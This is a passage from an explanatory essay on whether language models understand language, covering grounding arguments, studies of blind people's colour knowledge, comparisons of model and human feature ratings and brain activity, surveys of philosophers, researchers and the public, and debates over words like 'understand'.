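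The experiment shows how a link between two kinds of input can arise without anyone training for it directly. It is weaker evidence about links to the world, because the objects in the simplest version were tokens that people had chosen and typed.

### What a sceptic can still say

The internal states found in these networks do not refer to wooden discs or the streets of New York unless something other than structure connects the networks to them. The states that researchers read as a board in Othello-GPT would equally fit any other system with the same pattern of changes. Defenders of reference in language models need a further argument, such as Coelho Mollo and Millière's, which appeals to causal information and a history of selection. The interventions help that argument by showing that the network uses these states.

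*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) argues that moving from symbols to vectors changes nothing, because the parts of a vector are connected only to other symbols. The experiments count against a strong version of this claim, because a state that tracks a robot's position, and changes the output accordingly when researchers alter it, is more than a link between words. They do not refute a weaker version, since the robot and its grid also reached the model as symbols.

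Harnad, who denies that language models have any grounding, suggests in *Language writ large* (2025) that some of their coherence may come from constraints built into human language, which become visible at very large scale. The colour results fit this suggestion well, since simple word counts contain part of the pattern. Pavlick could accept it too, because her argument requires only that the structure is in the text and that models learn it. She and Harnad would still disagree about whether learning that structure gives the model's words any meaning of their own.

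This evidence doesn't refute Searle's position either, because the man in the room could carry out an intervention by hand without learning that there was a game.

Most of the clean results, however, come from small networks in closed domains with exact rules. Beckmann and colleagues say it remains an open question what more complicated settings require. In large models, researchers have traced how individual answers were produced, but parts of each calculation remain unexplained, and the makers have usually replaced those models since. There is strong evidence that training a network to predict can lead it to form internal models and use them. It is still unknown how much of a current language model's output depends on such internal models and how much on shortcuts like the actors' names.

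## Comparisons with people

People can also provide evidence about which kinds of contact with the world a concept requires. If someone blind from birth has the concept of red, then seeing red is not necessary for having it. Language models can provide evidence about whether text is sufficient. If a model trained only on text lacks something that people know about red, then learning from that text in that way was not enough.

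Blind people can touch, hear, move and talk to others, which is enough for grounding in Harnad's view, so their success with visual words does not show that people can do without grounding altogether. When a language model fails, a later model may succeed, and even then its success shows only that text contains the information, not that people learn it from text.

### What people born blind know

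The English philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He argued that such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow and think that yellow was how a marigold feels. In 1985, however, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Later studies found that blind adults know that red and orange are similar and that both differ from blue and green.

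A person can know which colours are alike without knowing what colour anything is. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, by checking whether they used few words and chose the same ones. In the table, higher numbers mean closer agreement or easier description.

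| | Sighted people's agreement with the sighted group | Blind people's agreement with the sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour, the part of appearance that is easiest to put into words. Sighted participants made piles of white, pink or black-and-white animals, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people say, they should have done best on colour.

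Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. In one task, participants heard the names of three animals and chose the one with the most different shape. For parrot, ostrich and giraffe, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted participants to say that sharks have scales (55% versus 20%). Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so in this case inference was more accurate than sight.

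This explains the poor result for colour, because an animal's colour is hard to infer from its kind. Polar bears, swans and sheep, for example, are all white. Another possible explanation, from Locke, is that a blind person who hears that polar bears are white has no memory of white to attach to the word. Kim and colleagues could not fully rule this out. They also noted that city dwellers in general know little about animals, and that blind people may agree more with sighted people about familiar things such as fruit.

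Blind people do better when a colour depends on what an object is for. Barratt, in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, describes a later experiment in which blind people, much like sighted people, used only the category of new objects to infer how their colours would vary. Blind people know, for instance, that two strawberries are more likely to be the same colour than two cars.

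Blind and sighted people also differ in how they use and think about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

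These studies are small, but together they make it hard to argue that colour words are meaningless to someone who has never seen colour. Blind people can reason with the words, extend them to new cases and correct their mistakes. They lack the experience of seeing red and some of the detailed knowledge that comes with it, but nobody concludes that their word "red" refers to something other than red. So the fact that a language model has never seen red is not enough to show that its word "red" fails to refer.

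### Colour from text alone

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Many colours help one object in each pair serve its purpose but are useless or distracting for the other.

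All three groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker wanted. One said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. The table shows how closely the groups agreed, with 1 meaning that they put everything in the same order. The last column shows agreement on a finer test, the difference in colours between the two objects in each pair.

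| Groups compared | Number of colours | Difference within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 recovered much of the pattern, so language evidently contains information about how colourful things are. Hauptman and colleagues also took the results to mean that people and models learn this information in different ways. That is plausible, but with only 30 pairs of objects, the gap between 0.51 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's explanations do not settle the matter either. It justified its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen", which describes a sighted person's evidence rather than its own.

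Stanford (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers asked people and GPT-3.5 questions about colour that have no factual answer, such as what colour the number three is, what colour anger is, and what colour goes with the made-up word "gricker". GPT-3.5 got surprisingly far by statistical inference, but it differed from people in significant ways. This agrees with the earlier finding that word vectors capture part of the arrangement of colours people see. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colours go with various concepts correlate strongly with people's. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, so their result does not show what a model can learn from text alone.

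### Rating thousands of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and models on about 4,442 words and 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, were not directly about the senses or the body. Six were about how much people experience the thing through each sense, counting sensations inside the body as one sense. Five were about how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or feet.

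The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and each rated the words four times. They received almost the same instructions as the people. The researchers asked how much human beings experience a thing through smell, because asking how much the model did produced the reply that it had no body.

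Xu and colleagues then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agree with one another. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Trained on images | Other features (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

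When GPT-3.5 rated how good or bad things are, its ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings, so a model can learn some features very well from text. Its ratings for smell and taste matched people's much less closely.

Comparing one feature at a time can miss how features work together. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people think of pasta as more like noodles than roses. The researchers therefore used *representational similarity analysis*, which measures how similar each pair of words is according to a person and according to a model, then compares the two sets of similarities. With OpenAI's models, agreement was highest for features unrelated to the senses, a little lower for the senses, and far lower for movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

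Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe how they move, which leaves a model less to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings are consistent with both explanations, but only the second supports Harnad.

Training with images seemed to help, as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on features closely related to vision. The strength of a feature's relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in these improvements, and for about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvements over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, although neither model has a sense of touch. Xu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from images carries over to related senses, as people who have seen an object can often recognise it by touch.

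This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than access to pictures, and neither company has published enough about its training to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which makes it doubtful that GPT-4 needed images to improve. The two 2025 studies also disagree about how GPT-4 was trained. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models trained on images. If Xu and colleagues are right, GPT-4's answers about fairy tale books are weaker evidence about what information language contains.

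Further training can also narrow the gap. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a recent study substantially improved models' ratings of sensory and bodily features by training them on some of the human ratings. The models in Xu's comparison date from 2023, so their scores do not show the limit of what models trained on text can do. They do show that a model can write fluently about flowers and still misjudge how much people experience them through smell.

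### Brain recordings

Researchers have also compared activity inside models with activity in people's brains. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models against recordings of people reading or listening to language. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's activity, then tested it on sentences they had not used to fit it. Apart from noise, the best transformers predicted nearly all of the variation in brain responses to sentences. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* describes studies in which word vectors that change with context matched brain activity better than fixed ones.

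A close match of this kind may have little to do with sentence structure. Some untrained transformers predict brain activity well. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor* reports that the match depends mainly on the meanings of the content words and much less on word order. Two sentences about cooking share many words and produce similar brain activity, so a model can do well by detecting the shared topic.

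Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, designed sentences to remove this advantage. (This is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) They wrote six groups of 18 sentences, using mostly the same words within each group. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all 108 sentences, usually four times each, in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain.

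The researchers compared the brain activity with several ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averages the sentence's word vectors and so ignores word order. Another is a graph of how the parts of the sentence are related. A hybrid method keeps separate vectors for the person acting, the thing acted on and so on. The table gives the results for pairs of sentences from the same group. It also shows how well each method matched 502 other people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning.

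| Representation | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | not given | 0.838 |

A negative number means that sentences the model represented as more similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers represented the two sentences about the cameraman as too similar. When the researchers included pairs from different groups, which share few words, the transformers and the simple average did equally well, so the difference would not have appeared with an ordinary collection of sentences.

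Fodor and colleagues conclude that "human-like linguistic behaviour does not entail human-like linguistic representations". They stress that transformers do encode who did what to whom, and GPT-4's ratings support this, since they matched people's ratings better than any other method. The hybrid method also used GPT-4 to label the roles. For some transformers, the researchers represented each sentence as the average of its token vectors, which may have blurred information that the network uses.

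The brain measurements are also hard to interpret. All the correlations were small, and the match between brain activity and people's own ratings was close to zero. Fodor and colleagues suggest the tasks were too different, because the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time while the raters compared two. Still, if people's judgements about meaning fail this test, a transformer's failure is weak evidence that it fails to capture the meaning. The study is much better evidence that earlier matches between models and brains came mostly from individual words.

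### Why similar representations need not have the same meaning

Representational similarity analysis compares only how similar items are to one another within each system. Putnam's argument applies here too, because these patterns of similarity do not determine what the words refer to. A good match between a model and people is still evidence of shared meaning for those who, like Piantadosi and Hill, think meaning lies mostly in the relations among concepts.

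A match can also come from something unrelated to meaning, such as sentence length. In the scanner, any two long sentences produced similar activity, whatever they were about. A model whose vectors reflected only length would have matched some of that activity, so the researchers had to control for length.

Different representations also do not imply different meanings. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* compared how strongly blind and sighted people associate words with each of the senses, and its title refers to touch making up for missing sight. Two people can connect "cup" with different sensations and still talk about the same cups. Likewise, the blind participants who said that hippos have fur were mistaken about hippos, which is only possible if their word referred to hippos. A language model that gives "kick" a strange rating for leg movement may be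 making the same kind of mistake. But nobody doubted that the blind participants were talking about hippos, while researchers dispute whether the model's "kick" refers to kicking.

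## What philosophers, researchers and the public say

The dispute over whether a model's "kick" refers to kicking is mostly among experts, and surveys have measured how their views divide. Surveys can show how common a view is, which other views go with it, and how people use the word "understand", but not whether a machine understands. A majority may be wrong, and two people who give the same answer may have interpreted the question differently.

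### Philosophers on the Chinese room

In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them working in English-speaking countries, to take a survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. One question read, in full, "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists it among 60 specialised questions. The organisers put each of these to about a sixth of the participants, who could also choose to answer the rest.

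Of the roughly 1,030 philosophers who answered, 67% chose or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% towards "understands", and 15% gave some other answer. The figures were almost the same among people who received the question at random, so the volunteers did not distort the result.

The question does not specify who or what might be doing the understanding. Churchland and Churchland thought the room does not understand Chinese, yet they rejected Searle's argument. People who favour the robot reply could also answer "doesn't understand" and still expect a robot to understand. Someone who favours the virtual mind reply could give either answer, depending on whether they take "Chinese room" to include any mind the program creates. So although 67% doubt that the room understands, the share who accept Searle's conclusion about all programs is probably smaller.

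Excluding "other" answers, 40% of philosophers of cognitive science said the Chinese room understands, compared with 19% of other respondents. Studying cognitive science may make the idea more convincing, or the field may attract people who already find it convincing. Respondents who said the room understands were also less likely to be dualists about consciousness.

Another question in the survey asked what grounds intentionality. It bears more directly on present-day systems because its options were rival theories. About 720 philosophers answered, and they could choose more than one option, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

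| Option | Share | Related view in the debate about machines |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or teleological | 34.7% | Coelho Mollo and Millière: causes and a history of selection make a state about something |
| Interpretational | 15.1% | Dennett: crediting a system with beliefs is a way of predicting what it does |
| Primitive | 13.7% | Nothing more basic explains intentionality |
| Phenomenal | 12.6% | Searle: meaning depends on the conscious mind |
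| Inferential | 9.5% | Piantadosi and Hill: meaning comes largely from conceptual role |
| Other | 22.3% | |

Only about one philosopher in eight based intentionality on consciousness, so most of those who denied that the room understands probably had another reason. One possible reason is causal, since nothing obvious connects the man's characters to hamburgers. But training may have given a current language model such a connection to the world. The 2020 answers about the room are therefore a poor guide to what the same philosophers would say about that model.

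The survey asked separately which groups have some conscious members. For current AI systems, 3% accepted that some are conscious and 82% rejected it. For future AI systems, 39% accepted it and 27% rejected it. PhilPapers didn't ask about the Chinese room in its first survey, in 2009, and ran the second two years before ChatGPT's release, so these figures can't show whether language models have changed philosophers' minds.

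### An even split among language researchers

Researchers who work on language software were more evenly divided. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed them in May and June of that year (NLP stands for natural language processing). They analysed answers from 327 people who had each published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. That was about 5% of everyone who met this condition. The survey included three statements about understanding:

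- Some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". 51% agreed.
- The same is true of some *multimodal* model, for example one that also learns from images or a robot's sensors. 67% agreed.
- Tests that use only text can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. 36% agreed.

The first statement is easy to accept because it requires only that "some" model "could" understand, and that model need not exist yet. A researcher who thought that GPT-3 understood nothing could still agree with it. Anyone who thought that GPT-3 understood a little would have had to agree, so at most 51% of respondents could consistently have held that view. Yet in the paper's own summary, respondents are split over "whether language models understand language". Repeating the result in that form turns a claim about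 what is possible into a claim about existing systems.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many complained that this made the questions harder, but only 3–5% answered that a question was ill-posed. The survey offered no neutral answer and told people to pick a side if they leaned even slightly towards it. The 51% figure therefore reflects respondents' views on what "understand" should mean as well as their views on models.

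The gaps between the three results are easier to interpret, since each person probably used the word in one sense throughout. At least 16% must have thought that images or sensors could let a model understand when text alone could not. At least 15% must have thought that a model could learn to understand from text, but that no text-only test could measure how well it understood.

Answers also varied by gender and region. Among men, 58% agreed with the first statement, compared with 37% of women. Among researchers in the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If the sample had matched the membership and each group had answered the same way, about 45% would have agreed. The even split is therefore partly a result of who took the survey, 37% of whom had heard about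 it on Twitter.

Researchers who agreed that a text-only model could understand were also more likely to think that recent progress was leading towards artificial general intelligence (a correlation of 0.42). They were less likely to think that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve important problems (−0.38), or that the field focused too much on building larger models (−0.35). Michael and colleagues suggest that some answers partly express sincere belief and partly signal which camp the respondent belongs to.

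Respondents knew how divided they were on the first statement, guessing on average that 49% would agree. They were far less accurate in guessing how many would agree that existing methods, at a larger scale, could solve practically any important problem in their field. They guessed 47%, but only 17% agreed.

### Later polls of researchers

No poll published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated either question with philosophers, AI researchers or cognitive scientists. The closest polls cover related ideas.

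*Research Community Perspectives* (2025) reports a survey about the word "intelligence". Of the 303 researchers surveyed, in fields including language technology, machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience, 29% regarded current systems as intelligent. The criteria they agreed on most were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, which are all matters of competence. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the same people might answer differently now. Their answers are little evidence of whether a model's words refer to anything.

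In a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that making language models larger was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. This was a forecast about one method of improving AI, so someone could agree with it and still think that existing models understand English.

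### The public

Most surveys of the public ask about experience, such as consciousness or feelings, rather than understanding. In a study published in 2024, the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience from 1 to 100, and 67% chose a rating above 1. That figure includes anyone who chose 5 as well as anyone who chose 95, so it does not mean that two thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious.

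Surveys that word the question differently give much lower numbers. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, about one in five US adults said that some AI systems were already sentient. In 2024 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 838 members of the US public and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The public's median answer was 5% for 2024 and 60% for 2100. The researchers' was 1% for 2024 and 70% for 2100.

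These results are compatible. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels anything might well choose a rating above the minimum, say no when asked whether any AI system is sentient, and answer "5%" when asked for a probability. Headlines based on each answer alone would give very different impressions of what that person believes.

People also distinguish between a machine's competence and its conscious experience. In 2025 Colombatto, Fleming and the philosopher Jonathan Birch had 410 people rate a language model's mental abilities and then make decisions with its advice. Participants who credited the model with more intelligence, such as the ability to reason and plan, were more likely to accept its advice. Those who credited it with more conscious experience were, if anything, less likely to accept it.

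Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 study also found that people who used ChatGPT more frequently attributed more consciousness to it, but it could not show why. Talking with the model may make it seem more like a person, or people who already see it that way may enjoy using it more. If conversation is the cause, the effect could be widespread. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, found that 52% of American adults used language models and that 65% of users had held spoken conversations with one. The figure for users comes from a January 2025 survey of 500 people, with a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025).

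### Counting the verbs

Surveys record what people say when someone asks them about AI. Other researchers have studied how people write about AI when nobody has asked.

Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries and counted how often writers paired "AI" or "ChatGPT" with mental verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows". The pairings were rarer than they had expected. The most common verb with "AI" was "needs" (661 times), and the most common with "ChatGPT" was "knows" (only 32 times). Many of the sentences did not credit the machine with a mind. "AI needs large amounts of data", for example, uses the verb in the same way as "the car needs petrol". Counts of verbs alone can therefore overstate how often writers treat a program as a person.

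In 2024 Myra Cheng and colleagues published a method that takes the rest of the sentence into account. Given a sentence such as "The model understands the question", it hides the words "the model" and has a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

A = log (P_human / P_nonhuman)

where P_human is the total probability of pronouns for people, such as "he" and "she", and P_nonhuman is that of pronouns for things, such as "it". If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.3 and "it" has 0.1, the score is log 3. A positive score means that the sentence reads more like a sentence about a person.

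Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to 15 years of research papers and to news stories about them. The scores rose steadily over the period and were highest in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. The two studies are compatible because a sentence can describe a machine in human terms without using a mental verb, and mental verbs can be rare in news overall but common in writing about language models.

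Companies use such verbs too. *Research Community Perspectives* quotes OpenAI as saying that its base models "can understand" language and code, and that its o1 models "think before they answer".

Writers' use of these terms does not establish what they believe. *Research Community Perspectives* uses the term "AI" because it is common, while noting that most of the researchers surveyed do not accept that current systems are intelligent. Similarly, a researcher may write that a model "understands" a question as shorthand for "responds appropriately to".

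Recent papers are also less reliable evidence of how people use words, because people did not choose all the words in them. Keller and Eisenmann cite a vocabulary analysis suggesting that language models had processed about 10% of the scientific abstracts published in 2024. If those models tend to describe other models as understanding things, the count will rise even if researchers' own habits do not change. Counting spoken words does not entirely avoid the problem. Keller and Eisenmann also cite a study which found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release.

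## Why some researchers avoid the word, and what they measure instead

Researchers who answered Michael and colleagues' survey had to decide for themselves what "understand" meant, and many complained about it. Other researchers avoid the word altogether when they describe machines. Their reasons differ, and a person can accept one without the others. For example, someone might find the word clear enough but still think it misleads the public.

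### Too vague to test

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game because he thought the question too meaningless to discuss. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that he did not treat success in the game as logically guaranteeing thought.

Marvin Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), took a similar line on "understand". Minsky, who helped to found AI research at MIT, used the example of a 1965 program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems written in English. One of them concerns Bill, his father and "Bill's father's uncle". The uncle is twice the father's age, and in two years the father's age will be three times Bill's. Their present ages add up to 92, and the question is how old Bill is. The hard part is turning the words into equations:

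U = 2F

F + 2 = 3(B + 2)

U + F + B = 92

Solving the equations gives Bill's age as 8, his father's as 28 and the uncle's as 56. Bobrow's program relied on a couple of hundred facts about words. It treated "is" as usually meaning "equals", and it had no information connecting "age" and "old" with time. It also did not work out what "Bill's father's uncle" means. With one equation fewer, it would have treated this phrase and "Bill's father" as meaning the same thing, because they look alike.

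Minsky declined to say whether the program understood the sentences. He asked whether several hundred thousand tricks might capture meaning if several hundred did not. He felt no obligation to define "mean" and "understand" just because others had been trying for five thousand years. Words are "only social things", he wrote, and these two had led earlier thinkers into "a maze of unproductive superstitions".

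Minsky still used the word "understand", but he stopped looking for its definition and preferred to study how a mind deals with something definite, such as the number three. A child can recognise three things by counting them, matching them against a standard set, or seeing them as a pair and a single or as a square with one corner missing. Minsky thought that none of these was the real meaning of "three". If one method fails, the child can try another, whereas a person or machine with only one method would get stuck and could not really understand the number.

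The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. People agree about what a submarine does, but English speakers happen not to call it swimming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker made a related charge against Searle in 1997. He said Searle was only exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use unless certain typical conditions hold, and that nothing scientific depended on this. Pinker also cited a story about aliens who cannot believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

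The comparison with submarines fits some disputes, because two people who agree about everything a system does, how it works and how it came to be may be arguing only about a verb when they disagree about whether it understands. Most people who ask whether a system understands know far less about it. A doctor who wonders whether a program understands a disease, for example, does not know what it will do with her next patient. Searle would also deny that his dispute was verbal, since he thought that whether a program's states are about hamburgers is a matter of fact, whichever verb people use.

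### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) objected to researchers using "understand" to name parts of their programs, a use they hardly noticed. A procedure runs the same way whatever its name, but people who read the program take the name as a description. McDermott called such names *wishful mnemonics*. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his argument that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent". The name may mislead many people, most of all the researcher. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince people that it carries out some part of understanding.

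The same test works on stored facts. A program might contain the line IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), which looks like knowledge about happiness. McDermott replaced STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, and the line became much less impressive. An essay on the website Read the Sequences replaces every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell from this whether the program was meant to represent happiness, apples or hamburgers, because the knowledge the line seemed to contain came from the reader's understanding of the English words.

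Searle used a similar observation four years later to argue that no program understands anything. McDermott's conclusion was weaker, because he allowed that researchers could show that a program had some part of understanding. If a program called G0034 answers new questions about new stories, that is evidence, regardless of its name, that it has some part of understanding.

Mitchell showed that by 2021 the habit had spread well beyond program code. An IBM executive said the company's Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The lead researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, said it "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match. Mitchell also counts the names of tests as wishful mnemonics. When programs beat the human scores on tests named after reading comprehension and language understanding, headlines said computers were getting better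 than humans at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of those skills, and programs could solve many of them with shortcuts. Mitchell accepts that researchers may use such words as shorthand, but she thinks the words also influence how experts see their own systems.

McDermott's objection also applies to language models, because researchers name their parts after training, even though nobody names them beforehand. Researchers tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku's diagnosis labelled some of its features "preeclampsia". Queloz and Beckmann note that "the" preeclampsia feature is shorthand for several features with slightly different contents, so the label makes the model look tidier than it is. But the researchers' evidence was that suppressing the features changed the symptom the model suggested, which would be just as informative if they had called the features G0034.

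### What readers take the word to mean

For most of history, only people produced fluent and relevant language, so a fluent reply suggests a mind behind it. According to *LLMorphism* (2026), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan warned in 2024 that talking with a language model can create the illusion of being with a thinking creature, although such models are not grounded in the world as humans are.

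Freire and colleagues call this effect *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Even simple shapes can prompt such impressions: in a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched an animation of triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Grammar may contribute too, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program where English usually puts a speaker. Freire and colleagues add that users may respond to a program as if it had a human-like mind even when they know what it is. They recommend describing one capacity at a time and matching each description to the evidence for that capacity, rather than rejecting all mental descriptions of machines.

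Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same complaint about the term "artificial intelligence". She says it was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a heading for a grant proposal that covered programming languages, neural networks and self-improving machines, and they wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics. The term now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech or generate text, as well as software that is claimed to identify criminals from their faces. Bender thinks the shared name suggests that a single technology can do all these things, and that audiences who know science fiction readily believe it. She describes claims to have achieved general "natural language understanding" as widespread and unsupported.

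Bender is right that the success of a protein program is no evidence that other software can recognise criminals. But she also describes AI systems as all separate and built for particular purposes, which no longer fits language models well, because a single model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems.

The risk that the word "understand" will mislead the public could be a good reason for caution even if some models did understand. But someone who hears that a language model "only predicts the next word" may also be misled, and expect it to fail at tasks that current models do well. Avoiding the word therefore does not guarantee that the public will have accurate beliefs. Describing each capacity separately, as Freire and colleagues advise, would help people avoid both overestimating and underestimating models.

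### When the answer makes no difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers machines that use language as well as people do in every context. If a thought experiment still showed that they did not "really" understand, nobody could test for real understanding, and it would make no difference to anything people use language for. The same article describes a person who is asked for the sum of 5 and 7. She answers 12, but she consciously experienced hearing a question about 10 and 14. Nobody else could detect the mismatch, and her answer would be just as useful.

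Queloz and Beckmann use the term *indifferentists* for people who think that if a model produces the outputs people want, nobody should worry much about how it does so. More people act on this view than defend it in print.

Avoiding the word "understand" is sensible when people can check the output. Once Lean had accepted the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, nobody needed to know whether the model had understood the problem in order to believe the result. Avoiding the word is less helpful when people have to act before they can check. A doctor with a puzzling case cannot assume that a program's diagnosis is good, because that is what she is trying to find out.

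### Definitions that come with a test

Some researchers have kept the word but tied it to a test. Schank, for example, defined SAM's understanding as its ability to build a causal chain of what happened in a story. AI researchers Herbert Simon and Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that settling whether a computer understands requires a definition that provides a test. They thought Searle had refuted the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand, but had not refuted the claim that a program could meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. They held that somebody had already written such a program.

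Simon and Eisenstadt took their criterion for understanding from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The *intension* of "horse" is whatever determines which things the word applies to. On their view, a system understands the word if it uses the right intension, and it can learn one by associating the word with what its sensors detect. They looked at three existing programs and concluded that computers do understand. They added that this is easier to show for a machine than for a person, because researchers can see exactly how the machine works.

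Their definition makes the question answerable by assuming something that Searle denied. He held that a man inside a robot could process signals from a camera without learning what any symbol meant, and he would say the same of a program that sorts horses from donkeys. Simon and Eisenstadt compared the Chinese room to the horse Clever Hans and said that close observation of the man would expose him. According to the encyclopedia, they did not explain how this would work or how it would affect the argument.

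A more recent definition comes from research on scientific databases. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, says that a machine understands a statement, such as "Protein X carries a sugar chain at position 62", to the degree that it can pass five tests.

- *Check:* the machine compares the statement with its rules and with the information it already holds, and gives a reason for its verdict. If its records show that protein X has only 50 positions, it rejects the statement for that reason.
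- *Connect:* it links the terms to its existing records, here the ones for protein X and for the sugar chain.
- *Derive:* it draws consequences and records how it reached them, for example that protein X belongs to the class of sugar-carrying proteins.
- *Act:* it runs the programs that its makers have attached to the terms, such as one that converts the structure of the sugar chain into another notation.
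- *Delimit:* it reports what it covers, how recent its information is and how confident it is, and it refuses questions that fall outside this.

The last test addresses a weakness of many scientific databases, where by convention a missing statement is not evidence of anything. If no record mentions a sugar chain at position 80, a user cannot tell whether the protein has none there or nobody has entered the information. A system that declares which proteins it covers completely can answer that question.

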